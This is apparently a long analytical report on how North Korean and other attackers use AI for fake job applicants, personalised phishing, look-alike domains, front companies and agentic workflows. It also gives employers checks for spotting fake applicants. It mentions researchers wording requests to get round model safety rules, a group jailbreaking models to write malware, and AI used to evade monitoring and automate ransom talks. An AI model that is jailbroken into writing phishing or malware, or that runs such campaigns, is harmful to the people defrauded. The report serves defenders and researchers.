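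Warnings to employers may do more damage, because losing a job costs the worker a salary. Microsoft uses machine learning to flag suspicious accounts in its customers' networks, and its analysts check them before the company alerts the customer. In a post last updated in January 2026, Agarwal and Jamodkar, who work on this service, reported that Microsoft sent more than 200 notifications and protected more than 40 organisations in one operation against Jasper Sleet.

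### Checks that still expose a fake applicant

Poor English used to be a useful sign of a fake applicant. The July 2026 alert still lists profiles that read like bad machine translation, but adds that language models can now produce convincing ones. Checks are more reliable when they test things a model can't write, starting with the applicant's past. In July 2025, the FBI (2025) advised employers to confirm earlier jobs and degrees directly with the companies and universities. This exposes an invented career, but a stolen one may pass because the real person did attend the university. The employer therefore also has to establish that the applicant is that person.

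To detect fake applicants, the FBI recommends searching the hiring system for other candidates with the same résumé text or contact details. Comparing applicants this way might also reveal the reused photograph. Microsoft suggests checking that the phone number is not an internet number and that no other profile uses it. It also prefers speaking to references by phone or video over emailing them, because whoever wrote the application can easily write an emailed reference too.

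During a video interview, the employer can ask for an unobscured background and have the applicant hold an identity document up to the camera. The FBI also suggests asking the applicant to point the camera out of a window and describe the area. The view may contradict the applicant's story, for example if the sky is dark when it is ten in the morning in Texas, where they claim to be. Waving a hand in front of the face may make a face-swapping program fail. Microsoft's March report lists other signs, such as speech that lags behind the lips, lighting on the face that doesn't change with the room, and tearing around the ears or glasses. Better software will presumably fix some of these faults, so their absence is weak evidence that the applicant is real. Repeated refusals to appear on camera are a warning sign regardless of the software.

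None of the video tests catches a caller like Jasmine, who shows her real face. To catch such a caller, the employer needs to keep images or recordings from the interview and compare them with the person who attends later meetings. According to the July 2026 alert, the person behind an account may even change with the time of day. The FBI recommends in-person fingerprinting or drug testing where possible. This makes the fraud harder, although accomplices have also stood in for workers at face-to-face meetings.

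Companies that hire through an agency often leave all the vetting to the agency. Microsoft calls staffing companies the easiest route in for North Korean workers, and McKenzie believes the agency that placed Jasmine's cell was a front run by an American facilitator. A client can still insist on meeting the contractor and checking the documents itself.

Employers have another chance to catch a fake applicant when they ship the work laptop. The FBI advises sending it only to the address on the applicant's identity documents, asking for proof if the applicant wants it sent elsewhere, and withholding access to company systems until the background check is complete. A worker using a stolen identity usually needs the laptop sent to a facilitator, who lives at a different address. If the laptop reaches the facilitator anyway, sign-in records may still expose the arrangement. Microsoft has seen a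 spike in "impossible travel" alerts among such new hires in their first months. These alerts mean that one account signed in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in that time.

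## Writing and adapting phishing messages

In its March 2026 report, Microsoft says attackers use AI to write fluent phishing messages in many languages, imitate internal or supplier correspondence, tailor messages with scraped data and remove language errors. It does not link any of these uses to a named group or campaign. It comes closest in its passage on malware, where it attributes AI-enabled "end-to-end lure development" to Coral Sleet. Its example there is fake company websites, so this may have little to do with email.

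### Foreign languages and corrected errors

Attackers who want to write in a language they don't know give the model a draft in their own language, or a description of the message and its reader. The model returns text that could pass for a native speaker's. Attackers used to pay a translator, use an online translation program or copy the wording of a genuine bank notice. Many probably kept to languages they knew.

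The main weakness is that attackers can't check a text they can't read. A Korean-speaking attacker won't notice if the model addresses a German finance director with the familiar *du*, or gives a Dutch tax form the name of its Belgian counterpart. A second model could catch some of these mistakes. The message may also be in the wrong language. If the shipping agent in Hamburg has always written in English to the Danish clerk at the furniture importer, a reminder in flawless Danish would look odd.

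Removing errors is an easier task for the model because attackers paste in a finished message. They already had spelling checkers, but those often miss a wrong preposition or a missing "the". Korean and Russian speakers easily leave out "the" because their languages have no articles.

Too much correction can make a phishing message less convincing. If a manager types in lower case and never uses full stops, a polished paragraph under that manager's name will look strange to the staff. A model may also "correct" the unusual spelling of a colleague's name. Correcting the language also doesn't make an implausible request, such as a chief executive asking for gift cards, more believable.

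### Sounding like a colleague or a supplier

If an attacker asks a model for a payment reminder from a shipping agent, for example, it will write a competent but generic message. If the attacker also supplies genuine emails from the company they want to imitate, the model can follow that company's greetings, layout and favourite phrases.

Attackers who had a company's genuine emails used to copy them, and some surely still do. A real invoice reminder with the bank details changed is about as close an imitation as anyone can make. An AI model helps more when the attacker needs a message the impersonated company never wrote, such as a reply to a clerk's question in a shipping agent's usual style.

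Without genuine emails, an attacker lacks the routine details of business correspondence, such as the invoice number, the container number and the name of the person who normally writes. A model can make these up, but a clerk can quickly check an invoice number. Leaving them out produces the vague "please see attached" message that many offices have learned to distrust. The quality of the imitation therefore depends mostly on what the attacker has already stolen, which is why a service like EvilTokens, with its chatbot for reading victims' inboxes, is so useful to fraudsters.

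### What the analysts had seen of Emerald Sleet

Emerald Sleet's members pose as academics and policy staff when writing to people who know many of both, so the group depends heavily on imitation. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast in March, Sherrod DeGrippo asked Greg Schlomer what uses of AI he was seeing in social engineering. He cited Emerald Sleet and recalled its newer habit of simply asking its targets questions.

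An attack like that consists only of text, so a filter has no link or attachment to examine. The expert may write back several times, so the persona's knowledge and tone have to stay convincing over days or weeks. A model could help a great deal with this, but Schlomer did not describe any message that the group had written with one. He argued more generally that AI removes the misspellings and punctuation mistakes that people learn to look for. DeGrippo then mentioned an earlier Microsoft publication, apparently the 2024 finding, about the group using models to create spear-phishing content.

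Both speakers made clear that the rest was hypothetical. DeGrippo imagined a prompt asking for an email in French, Italian or English with local expressions and a few deliberate mistakes, so it wouldn't look too perfect. DeGrippo said some mistakes just seem to be the way a person talks, while others give a phisher away. Making believable mistakes is probably harder than removing them, since a French academic makes different mistakes in English than a Korean one.

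Schlomer imagined an attacker impersonating a public figure. The attacker would give the model the figure's blog posts and emails the figure had sent the victim, then ask for a new message in the same style. Blog posts are easy to find, but the emails would normally have to come from a compromised inbox. The emails would be the better guide, since few people write a two-line email the way they write an essay. Even a perfect copy of the figure's style could fail if the attacker asked about something the figure and the victim had already settled by phone.

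Later in the year, researchers found more direct traces of the group's AI use. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* (August 2026) reports that Kimsuky, the group Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, used AI tools on its own systems to evade monitoring. *북한 김수키, 자체 AI 환경 구축 정황…해킹 자동화까지 노린다* (2026), an article in the South Korean daily Seoul Shinmun, reports that the group was using AI for more than writing phishing text. It appeared to be running a language model on its own server to analyse stolen documents with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

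Such a system could give Schlomer's imagined impersonator the searchable store of the victim's real correspondence that the impersonation needs, and no AI company would see the requests. The researchers found signs of document analysis, but the coverage does not mention imitating anyone's writing style.

In September the same newspaper reported that a security company had found records of OpenCode, an AI coding agent, and unfinished text in the group's malicious files and decoy documents (서울신문, *北, AI 에이전트로 ‘자동 해킹 공격’*, 2026). A blank where a name should be gives an expert good reason to be suspicious of a policy memo, but people leave blanks in templates too, so the unfinished text alone would prove little about AI use. The OpenCode records are much stronger evidence, although they could come from work on the malware and do not show that a model wrote the documents.

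### A different message for each target

The technique Microsoft calls "dynamic customization" starts with the short records that scraping produces. Phishers have long been able to insert details from such records into a standard letter with mail merge, which companies use to address customers by name. A model can instead change the whole story to suit the person. The clerk might get a reminder about a freight invoice, while the importer's designer, who posted last week about a trade fair in Milan, might get a question about the company's stand there.

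Any error in the record carries over into the message, which might congratulate the designer on a promotion that went to someone else with the same name. Accurate details can also raise suspicion. If a credit controller mentions the clerk's marathon time before the invoice, the clerk can tell that the sender has been reading their social media.

Hazell (2023) explained in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* that the effort of tailoring messages by hand limits their number and also affects the choice of victims. A small number of people hold much of the world's wealth and power, so attackers who must put effort into each message concentrate on them. Once tailoring a message takes almost no effort, attackers have reason to target everyone else as well.

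For a rough sense of the change in cost, suppose an attacker spends ten minutes reading about each target and ten minutes writing, and their time is worth $6 an hour. Each message then costs $2. Hazell estimated that Claude, then Anthropic's most capable model, could write 1,000 spear-phishing emails in under two hours for $10, or one cent each. Suppose also that one message in 1,000 leads to a payment, whether a person or a model wrote it.

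| | By hand | By model, unchecked | By model, with a one-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per message | $2.00 | $0.01 | $0.11 |
| Cost of 5,000 messages | $10,000 | $50 | $550 |
| Hours of human work for 5,000 | about 1,670 | almost none | about 83 |
| Writing cost per successful fraud | $2,000 | $10 | $110 |

An attacker who writes the messages by hand loses money unless the average victim pays more than $2,000. If a model writes them and nobody checks its output, a victim who pays $10 covers the cost of the writing. The wage and the success rate are guesses, but the wage doesn't matter much, because even at $1 an hour a message written by hand would cost 33 times as much as the model's. The model saves money only on preparation, and the attacker still has to pay for domains, email delivery and bank accounts to receive the money.

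Checking a message for one minute costs ten times as much as having the model write it, so attackers who want volume have a reason to skip the check. Nobody then catches errors like the namesake's promotion or the blank in the memo. The ten cents for a check is no obstacle for Emerald Sleet, which may be targeting a single nuclear expert.

Hazell's own experiment dates from early 2023 and is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 wrote a short program to collect the Wikipedia page of every British Member of Parliament elected in 2019, and GPT-3.5 turned the pages into biographies. OpenAI's models then wrote individual emails to more than 600 of them. In the published examples, a supposed constituent asks the member to read an attached report. GPT-3, an older model, wrote an email that could have been sent to any member, while GPT-4 used details about the member's knowledge of languages,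 work in Central Asia and trade-union family.

Hazell conceded that parts of the emails were exaggerated or contrived, and judged their realism without measuring whether anyone would click. Members of Parliament were also convenient targets because each has a Wikipedia page that volunteers keep up to date, which the importer's clerk presumably does not have.

### From Instagram posts to phishing emails

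But the clerk may well have a public Instagram account. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, tested what language models could do with such accounts. They picked 200 profiles at random from a pool of 10,000 and collected up to 20 posts from each, 3,268 in total. GPT-4o described the pictures. Five models then wrote emails based on the names, places, interests and events in the posts: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.3, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and smaller Gemma 7B.

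Each email combined one of seven kinds of deception, such as a tempting offer or a false security warning, with a kind of personal context: location, relationships, interests, sentiment or events. A jazz fan in New York might receive an offer of festival tickets. The models also adapted the style to the target's own writing. Schlomer instead imagined copying someone the target knows.

The models could decline if a profile contained too little information, and the researchers worded their requests to get around the safety rules. The models wrote 17,916 emails, about 90 per profile, and the researchers sent none of them. Gemini wrote only 1,423 and Gemma 5,045. Ten to fifteen posts were enough, because later ones added little new information.

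The emails used little of the personal information in the profiles. An average profile yielded eight or nine named people, places, organisations and similar details. The emails contained between 17 and 50, but only one or two of these came from the profile, and the models had invented most of the others. Some inventions are harmless to the attacker, because the jazz fan can't know that the festival has no ticket manager of that name. An invented mutual friend is much riskier. Llama also gave some invented senders implausible names, such as "ComedyLover".

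To rate the emails, the researchers had three language models answer yes or no on eight qualities and took the majority answer. Two people then rated 150 of the emails, and the models' ratings matched theirs almost 98 percent of the time. The researchers compared the AI-written emails with 3,937 real phishing emails from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. The rating models found personal details in 75 to 92 percent of the AI-written emails, depending on which model wrote them, but in only 8.6 percent of the real ones. They rated the sender as credible in 57 to 88 percent of the AI-written emails and 15 percent of the real ones.

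This comparison probably makes AI look better than it is. The real emails came from a service for reporting phishing, so someone or something had already identified them as phishing, and the most convincing ones are likely to be missing. The researchers had selected them as spear phishing, which they define as personalised, but the models found personal details in only about one in twelve, so many may have been ordinary phishing.

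In a second test, 70 people in the United States each rated three phishing emails, either all AI-written or all real, and two genuine office emails. On a scale from 1 (not at all suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious), the AI-written phishing averaged 2.75 and the real phishing 4.44. Participants who saw the AI-written phishing rated the genuine emails slightly more suspicious than the phishing, at an average of 3.11.

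However, the genuine emails came from the archive of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and a stranger's office email from that time can easily look odd. The participants also saw only screenshots, with links and personal identifiers removed.

Among 35 AI-written emails, participants tended to be less suspicious of those that seemed more personal. The rank correlation was −0.49, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites and 0 would mean they had no consistent relationship. With so few emails, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.7. The type of deception may explain some of the pattern. The emails that aroused the most suspicion were mainly security scares, romantic approaches and offers of a reward for information, which people may distrust however personal they are.

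The participants were not the targets, so they could judge whether an email looked personal but not whether the trip or friend it mentioned was real. An invented friend could therefore have lowered an email's suspicion score in the experiment but revealed the email as fake to the target. The correlation shows that apparent familiarity reassures strangers, but not how often the models' inventions would have alerted the targets.

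Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues put the cost at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email, although the prices and text lengths they give for GPT-4 come to about 1.2 cents. Either figure is close enough to Hazell's one cent that the table would look much the same. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably write better emails with fewer made-up details.

### Onyx Sleet's PDF files

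According to IntelFusions' summary, Microsoft reported in October that it had identified more than 100 PDF lures from August and September 2026, which it attributed to Onyx Sleet, another North Korean group. The group used the files, which contained details specific to their targets, in high-volume phishing against South Korean users. File metadata showed that the group had produced dozens at a time within minutes, and Microsoft considered it highly likely that they came from an AI platform. 서울신문's *北 해킹 조직, AI로 몇 분만에 한국 겨냥 피싱 수십개 제작* (2026) gives the same account, also based on Microsoft's analysis.

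A PDF usually contains its creation time, taken from the clock of the computer that made it. If dozens of files have creation times within a few minutes of each other, and nobody has altered those times, a computer generated the files in one batch. For example, 36 files in ten minutes is one every 17 seconds, too fast for a person to write each one from scratch.

The timestamps can't show when or how anyone wrote the text. A person could have spent all of August writing 36 letters and then converted them to PDF in one afternoon. Mail merge would also leave the same pattern. Dates are easy to change by resetting the computer's clock or editing the file, although it is hard to see why Onyx Sleet would want its lures to look mass-produced. A creation date also does not show whether the group sent the file or anyone opened it.

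The wording of the lures would be better evidence of AI use than the metadata. If they differ only in the name, employer and date, mail merge could have produced them, but if each has a different story in different sentences, a model very probably wrote them. "Target-specific details" could describe either kind. Microsoft may have had other reasons to suspect AI, such as the wording or traces of the software that made the files, but the summary mentions only the metadata.

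IntelFusions adds that quickly regenerating the lures makes them harder to block. Many security products recognise a known malicious file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single character produces a different hash. Any method of making many different files, including mail merge, gives an attacker this advantage.

A hundred files in two months is fewer than two a day, which seems low for high-volume phishing. Either Microsoft found only some of the files, or the group sent each one to many people, in which case the details were probably specific to an organisation or profession.

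Onyx Sleet also had little need for translation, since its members and their targets presumably all speak Korean. A model could still have helped them replace North Korean words and spellings with South Korean ones. If they did use AI, it mainly made them faster. The files are therefore fairly good evidence that a North Korean group can produce tailored lures in bulk, but they offer little support for Microsoft's claim about fluent phishing in foreign languages.

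## Look-alike domains and fake companies

Before sending a phishing email, attackers have to set up the domains, websites and servers it relies on, which Microsoft calls "resource development". To send the furniture importer's clerk a convincing reminder about the freight invoice, they need a sender's address that looks like the shipping agent's and a link to a page that seems to belong to the same firm. A careful clerk may look the firm up, so they also need a website with a telephone number and a few photographs of containers. Behind the linked page, a server has to record the clerk's password or deliver a malicious file.

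Attackers can sometimes skip part of this work. A criminal who has taken over the shipping agent's real mailbox doesn't need an imitation address, and EvilTokens sent its victims to Microsoft's genuine sign-in page. An attacker posing as a recruiter may invent the employer. The attacker then doesn't have to imitate anyone, but does have to build a whole fake company that a curious candidate can inspect.

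### Misspellings and added words

Suppose the shipping agent is called Tarnholt and its address is tarnholt.test. (Internet standards reserve .test for testing, so nobody can register these names.) The parts separated by dots are called labels. *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how language models judge domain names, explains that whoever registers a name can normally add labels to its left. The owner of cargo-desk.test can therefore create tarnholt.cargo-desk.test without asking Tarnholt or paying for another registration.

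In its *Digital Defense Report 2025*, published that October, Microsoft (2025) listed the usual ways of making a deceptive name. Applied to Tarnholt, they look like this:

- Typosquatting uses a small spelling error, as in tarnhlot.test.
- Homograph squatting uses characters that look alike. The letters "rn" resemble an "m", so tamholt.test could pass for the real address in small type.
- Combosquatting adds a word, as in tarnholt-invoices.test.
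- Level squatting puts the company's name in a subdomain, as in tarnholt.cargo-desk.test.

A short program can list such names without any AI. For the eight-letter name "Tarnholt", leaving out one letter gives 8 misspellings, swapping two neighbouring letters gives 7, replacing one gives 200 and inserting one gives 226, or 441 in total. Adding any of 50 ordinary business words to each misspelling, before or after it and with or without a hyphen, gives 88,200 more. Most of these would not fool anyone, but a person can pick out the ten most convincing in a few minutes.

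Criminals already use look-alike domains in bulk. *PhishReplicant* (2023) describes 822 similar names that served phishing sites imitating Amazon's Japanese shop. One address contained both "amazeon" and "amazom", combining misspellings with a deceptive subdomain. The researchers also tested a simple rule that flagged any subdomain one to three letter changes away from "amazon". It produced more than 4,500 false alarms on one day of Certificate Transparency logs, the public records of the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections.

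### Two networks in competition

Microsoft wrote in March 2026 that attackers have also used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to create look-alike domains. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial examples, which here are domain names. The discriminator receives both real and artificial names and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them.

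The standard objective expresses this contest in one formula:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here *G* is the generator and *D* the discriminator. *x* is a name drawn from the collection of real names, *p*<sub>data</sub>, and *z* is a set of random numbers drawn from a fixed distribution, *p*<sub>z</sub>. The generator turns *z* into an artificial name, *G*(*z*). *D* gives any name a score between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the name is real. The symbol 𝔼 means an average, and log is the natural logarithm. The discriminator is trained to make *V* as large as possible by scoring real names near 1 and artificial ones near 0. The generator is trained to make *V* small, which it can do only by getting higher scores for its names.

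In a toy example, a huge company called Tarnholt has several hundred real addresses, such as tarnholt-tracking.test and tarnholt-hamburg.test, and a GAN trains on all of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, the discriminator gives every real name the same score at each stage, and does the same for every artificial name.

| Stage | A typical artificial name | Score for real names | Score for artificial names | *V* |
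|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | qzhtrn.test | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.21 |
| Midway | tarnhol-cargo.test | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.14 |
| End | tarnholt-customs.test | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 |

At the start the generator produces random letters, which the discriminator spots easily. The first row of *V* is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.1), or −0.21. By the middle stage the generator has learned that real names begin with something like "tarnholt" and often continue with a hyphen and a word from the shipping trade. In the last row the discriminator is only guessing, and scores everything 0.5. In theory training ends there, with artificial names that follow the same patterns as the real ones, but it often stalls earlier. Text is also harder for GANs than pictures, because a letter can't be changed by a small amount in the way a picture can be made slightly lighter, so the generator gets less guidance on how to improve.

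The example works only because this Tarnholt has hundreds of addresses, while an ordinary shipping agent has one or two. A generator trained on one or two addresses could at best copy them, which wouldn't help an attacker because Tarnholt already owns them. Microsoft's 2025 report instead describes training on real names such as the addresses of popular brands, which would teach the generator what company addresses look like in general. It might then produce a believable name for some company, but not necessarily one the clerk would mistake for Tarnholt's.

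To imitate a chosen company, the attacker has to give the generator that company's name as an extra input. Lee, Yam and Chan (2020) did something similar for defence in *PhishGAN*. Their GAN turned pictures of ordinary text into pictures of look-alike text, which they used with a second model that identifies the domain being imitated. An attacker can't register a picture as a domain, so they would still have to find real characters that match it.

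GANs seem better suited to generating the domain names that malware uses to find its control server. Some malware generates long lists of names and tries them one after another, and security software can recognise many of these names because they look random. *DeepDGA* (2016) used a GAN to make artificial names that resembled real ones, then trained a stronger detector on them. An attacker could use such names to get past a detector, and they wouldn't have to resemble any particular brand because people don't read them. Microsoft's March passage lists command-and-control servers, phishing and password theft among the uses of GAN-generated domains, but it presents the whole technique as a way of imitating legitimate brands and services.

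### What supports the claim about GANs

The March passage closely follows one Microsoft published five months earlier. In both, the generator learns from real domains, the discriminator evaluates its output, and repeated refinement makes the fakes hard to tell from genuine addresses. The March passage is probably a reworking of the older text, so the two shouldn't count as separate findings. Neither names a group, a campaign or a domain that a GAN produced.

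In 2025 Microsoft wrote that criminals use GANs to evade detection "in targeted attacks", and that "AI automation", which it did not specify, can create thousands of impersonation domains within minutes for untargeted ones. In 2026 it omitted those figures and described rapid creation and rotation of domains "at scale". The 2025 version is odder, because a GAN helps least in a targeted attack. An attacker who wants to deceive one clerk needs one good name, such as tarnholt-invoices.test, which a person can think of in ten seconds.

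A domain name alone doesn't show whether it came from a GAN, a chatbot, a word list or a person. Analysts would need other evidence, such as the attacker's code, a seized computer or an advertisement for the tool on a criminal forum. Microsoft may have such evidence, but it cites none in either passage. *PhishGAN* and *DeepDGA* show that researchers can apply GANs to domain names, but not that criminals have done so.

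The same 2025 report profiles four groups of Nigerian fraudsters who specialise in business email compromise. For three of them, Microsoft lists the companies that supply their domains, including Namecheap, NameSilo and GoDaddy. It does not list AI among the tactics of any of the four. The profiles are short, so this omission proves little, but criminals can run this kind of fraud for years with domains bought from ordinary commercial services.

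A criminal who wanted AI to suggest names could ask a language model for fifty web addresses that a shipping company might use. This requires no training data or knowledge of neural networks, and the request looks like one from a small business choosing a name. Training a GAN for the same purpose seems like unnecessary work in 2026.

Registering look-alike domains has always cost more than thinking of names. A .com address typically costs about $10 a year, so a thousand cost about $10,000. Hazell put the cost of a model-written spear-phishing email at about one cent, so each domain costs about as much as a thousand messages. Some endings are much cheaper in the first year, and subdomains are free, but an attacker still has to set up hosting and replace whatever defenders block. The price also limits defenders. Microsoft advises organisations to register common variations of their own domain,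 but registering all 441 misspellings of Tarnholt's would cost over $4,000 a year under a single ending, so it would have to choose the few most likely ones.

Some criminals may well have used GANs to generate domains, since the method is public and criminals experiment. But Microsoft hasn't shown that GANs produce better names or take less effort than misspelling a real name or adding words to it.

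### Coral Sleet's invented companies

Microsoft discusses fake companies at greater length, starting with Coral Sleet. A fake employer has to withstand closer scrutiny than a fake invoice page usually does. A software developer who hears from a recruiter will probably look at the company's website, read about its product and check whether anyone seems to work there. If the site is convincing, the developer may agree to a technical test and run whatever code the recruiter sends.

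Fake businesses are a problem well beyond North Korea. Microsoft reported in 2025 that it had rejected 49,000 applications to its partner programmes over the previous year from people using false or stolen identities. It also wrote that AI lets scammers quickly generate websites, profiles and customer service chats, but it did not estimate how many of the rejected applicants had used AI.

Microsoft reported in March 2026 that the group Coral Sleet uses "development platforms" to create and manage convincing web infrastructure quickly. A development platform is a service on which programmers build, test and publish websites or apps. It can put a new site online within minutes and replace it just as fast. Microsoft doesn't name the platforms or call them AI platforms, though it mentions them right after a passage on attackers' use of AI models to build infrastructure.

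Microsoft calls the resulting infrastructure "high-trust" without explaining the term. It most likely means that the fake sites are hosted on a reputable service alongside thousands of legitimate ones. A company that blocked the whole service would also block software its own staff use. If so, the service's reputation helps Coral Sleet more than a cleverly misspelled domain would. Microsoft adds that the group uses this infrastructure to stage and test its attacks and to control infected computers.

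In its second finding, Microsoft reports that Coral Sleet has used agentic AI tools to support a "fully AI-enabled workflow" for developing lures from start to finish. The workflow includes making the fake company's website, setting up remote servers, and quickly testing and releasing malware. The group has also used AI coding tools to write and rework malware, in some cases after jailbreaking a model.

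A workflow can be "fully AI-enabled" without being fully automated, if an AI tool helps with each step while people stay in control. Microsoft doesn't show a website that the tools made, count the sites or explain how it learned about the workflow. The traces of AI it publishes come from the group's malware, so readers have only Microsoft's word about the websites. Microsoft still supports this claim much better than its claim about GANs, because here it names a group and describes what the group did.

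The workflow would suit Coral Sleet, which tests new attacks on real targets, drops those that fail and expands those that succeed. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Vlad H. dated the group's sudden acceleration to "the last six months, maybe even a little bit less", so it began around September 2025 or later. He compared the way the North Koreans work to a startup, with small teams free to experiment.

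Faster building matters a great deal to a group that works by trial and error. Suppose one fake company in twenty brings in a victim, and a small team builds them one at a time. Cutting the build time from a week to a day would shorten the expected wait for a success from about twenty weeks to about twenty days, even if the websites were no more convincing. The real gain would be smaller, since candidates take days to reply and somebody has to talk to them.

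However, AI may not fully explain the speed. Greg Schlomer said on the podcast that he and his colleagues had talked for years about how "scrappy" North Korean hackers are, so their habit of trying things and building on what works seems to predate their use of AI. Development platforms also make it quick to publish a website, whether or not AI writes the text.

Constant rebuilding could make the group harder to track. Analysts recognise attackers partly by their habits, such as which companies they use to register domains. Vlad H. imagined an autonomous program that researches registrars and sets up 20 domains for 20 different purposes, randomising every detail so that no pattern remains. He didn't say that Coral Sleet had done this.

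Coral Sleet has also been inserting malicious code into private GitHub repositories since April 2026, according to IntelFusions' summary of Microsoft's October report. Microsoft thought it highly likely that the group had built this capability with an AI development platform, but the summary doesn't give the evidence for that judgement.

### Jade Sleet's three front companies

From 8 to 12 June 2026, another North Korean group, Jade Sleet, posed as recruiters for a fake AI blockchain intelligence company. IntelFusions, which calls Jade Sleet TraderTraitor, reports that the group approached people working in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and recruitment. The group then did the same with two more front companies. For each of the three, it had separate domains and social media profiles and knew the industry.

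IntelFusions is not quite clear about the timing. Its opening sentence puts all three companies in one week of June, but its fuller account gives the five days for the first company and says only that the other two came after it. Three companies in five days would be impressive for a small team, but less so if the second and third followed later in the month.

Microsoft infers the use of AI from this timing. According to IntelFusions' summary of the argument, the campaign's speed and breadth show that Jade Sleet used generative AI to learn about its targets and reach more of them. The breadth is probably stronger evidence than the speed. A recruiter who writes to a blockchain engineer one day and a security researcher the next has to use the right terms with both and know what each would want from a new job. Language models are very good at supplying this knowledge, and they similarly help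 North Korean IT workers match false identities to job vacancies.

Still, as with the Onyx Sleet files, the dates show only when the recruiters made contact, so they don't rule out slow preparation by hand. The dates when the domains were registered and the social media profiles were created would be better evidence, especially if they all fell within the same few days. Several websites with the same unusual structure might also point to a single tool, although an ordinary website template would produce the same similarity. Microsoft may have checked all this, but the summary mentions only speed and breadth. It also omits how many people the recruiters contacted, how many answered and whether anyone lost money.

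The campaign is also surprising because in March Schlomer had counted Jade Sleet among the groups that were probably too bureaucratic to take up AI quickly. The recruiting campaign began less than three months later, and in October Microsoft placed Jade Sleet at the top stage of its adoption scale, alongside Coral Sleet and Jasper Sleet. The group may have changed very quickly, or it may have already been using AI in March without the analysts seeing it. Schlomer did say at the time that the research was at an early stage.

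Diamond Sleet, which Microsoft puts one stage below Jade Sleet on the scale, also invents businesses. IntelFusions reports that it has built fake telecommunications companies with matching personas and is again going after oil and gas companies, which it had not done since 2023. The summary doesn't cover what part AI played in creating those companies.

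## How much of the work attackers leave to AI

An attacker can use a single request to have a model draft a lure, summarise a job advertisement or suggest domain names, and then decide what to do with the answer. An agent, by contrast, keeps working by itself until it reaches its goal or someone stops it.

### One request or a loop

The difference appears in how attackers maintain a phishing campaign. Suppose the criminals who targeted the furniture importer are writing to 400 of the shipping agent's customers. Soon, spam filters are blocking half the messages, browsers are warning people away from the fake login page, and eleven recipients have replied with questions.

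If the criminals use a chatbot, one of them has to notice all this. That person looks at the delivery records, guesses that the wording is the problem, asks the model for a new version, reads it and sends it. Someone also has to replace the login page and answer the eleven replies, perhaps with drafts from the model. The model has no information about whether the new message got through unless someone types in the result.

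With an agent, the model receives the delivery records directly, picks an action such as rewriting the message, has another program carry it out, and then receives the new records. The criminals can let the agent run unattended or make it wait for approval before certain steps.

| Decision | One request at a time | Agent that needs approval | Agent left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to target | Person | Person | Person, unless the goal leaves it open |
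| Whether the message is failing | Person | Agent | Agent |
| What the new message says | Model drafts, person chooses | Agent drafts, person approves | Agent |
| When to send it | Person | Person | Agent |
| When to give up | Person | Person | Agent, within limits a person set |

Even in the last column, people start the campaign and can end it, but they lose the chance to catch a mistake before a victim sees it. The risk of a mistake grows with the number of steps. If each step has a 98 percent chance of going right, a 50-step run has about a 36 percent chance of finishing without a mistake. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is about 95 percent. Real agents do better than this because they can check results and try again, although they can't take back a message they have already sent.

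### What Microsoft had seen by the spring

In March 2026, Microsoft reported "early threat actor experimentation" with agents. It had not seen large-scale use, which it attributed mostly to reliability problems and operational constraints. Microsoft didn't explain the operational risk, but an unattended agent could, for instance, pay for a server with an account that identifies the group, or write to a security researcher by mistake. If the attackers use an AI company's model, the company may also have a record of the whole campaign.

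Microsoft mostly described attackers using AI as a research assistant, even after they had broken in. The company wrote that AI helped them plan how to move from one computer to the next, "rather than automating movement itself".

Coral Sleet doesn't match this description well, because Microsoft credited the group with a "fully AI-enabled workflow" that used agentic tools, which is hard to call an early experiment. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since one group is not large-scale use. They are also easier to reconcile if the tools were coding agents of the kind ordinary programmers use. Such an agent might spend twenty minutes building a website, running it and fixing the errors, then leave a person to decide whether to publish it. IntelFusions reports that in October Microsoft named one of these agents, Cursor, among the tools that had likely helped several North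 Korean groups with their code.

But Coral Sleet's workflow also included setting up remote servers and "rapid payload testing and deployment". Microsoft thought people generally kept control of deployment decisions, but it did not say how Coral Sleet divided that work between people and AI. "Not at scale" therefore seems a fair description of March 2026, though "experimentation" probably describes other attackers better than Coral Sleet.

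Vlad H., the analyst who tracks Coral Sleet, said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that within about three months AI models had become "almost autonomous", able to try several routes to a goal and write their own scripts. He was describing what an attacker could now do with a model that had full control of a computer, and did not say that Coral Sleet worked this way.

*Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (Microsoft, 2 April 2026) reported that there was "typically a human-in-the-loop" behind these attacks and that fully autonomous or agentic AI was not running the campaigns. "Typically" allows for exceptions, and Microsoft gave no count of them. The same post mentions that AI sometimes automates ransom negotiations, in which case a victim may be bargaining with software. "Human in the loop" is also a loose term that could describe someone who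 approves every email or someone who starts an agent and checks the results days later.

### The October ranking

Microsoft wrote on 29 October that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI, with "varying levels of adoption". IntelFusions lists the eight groups in the ranking and reports that Microsoft considered overall adoption high.

| Stage, highest first | Meaning | Groups |
|---|---|---|
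| Operationalized | AI is embedded across the whole workflow | Coral Sleet, Jade Sleet, Jasper Sleet |
| Accelerating | Presumably heavy use in parts of the workflow | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet |
| Expanding | Presumably use that has spread beyond the first trials | Emerald Sleet |
| Emerging | Experimental use | None |

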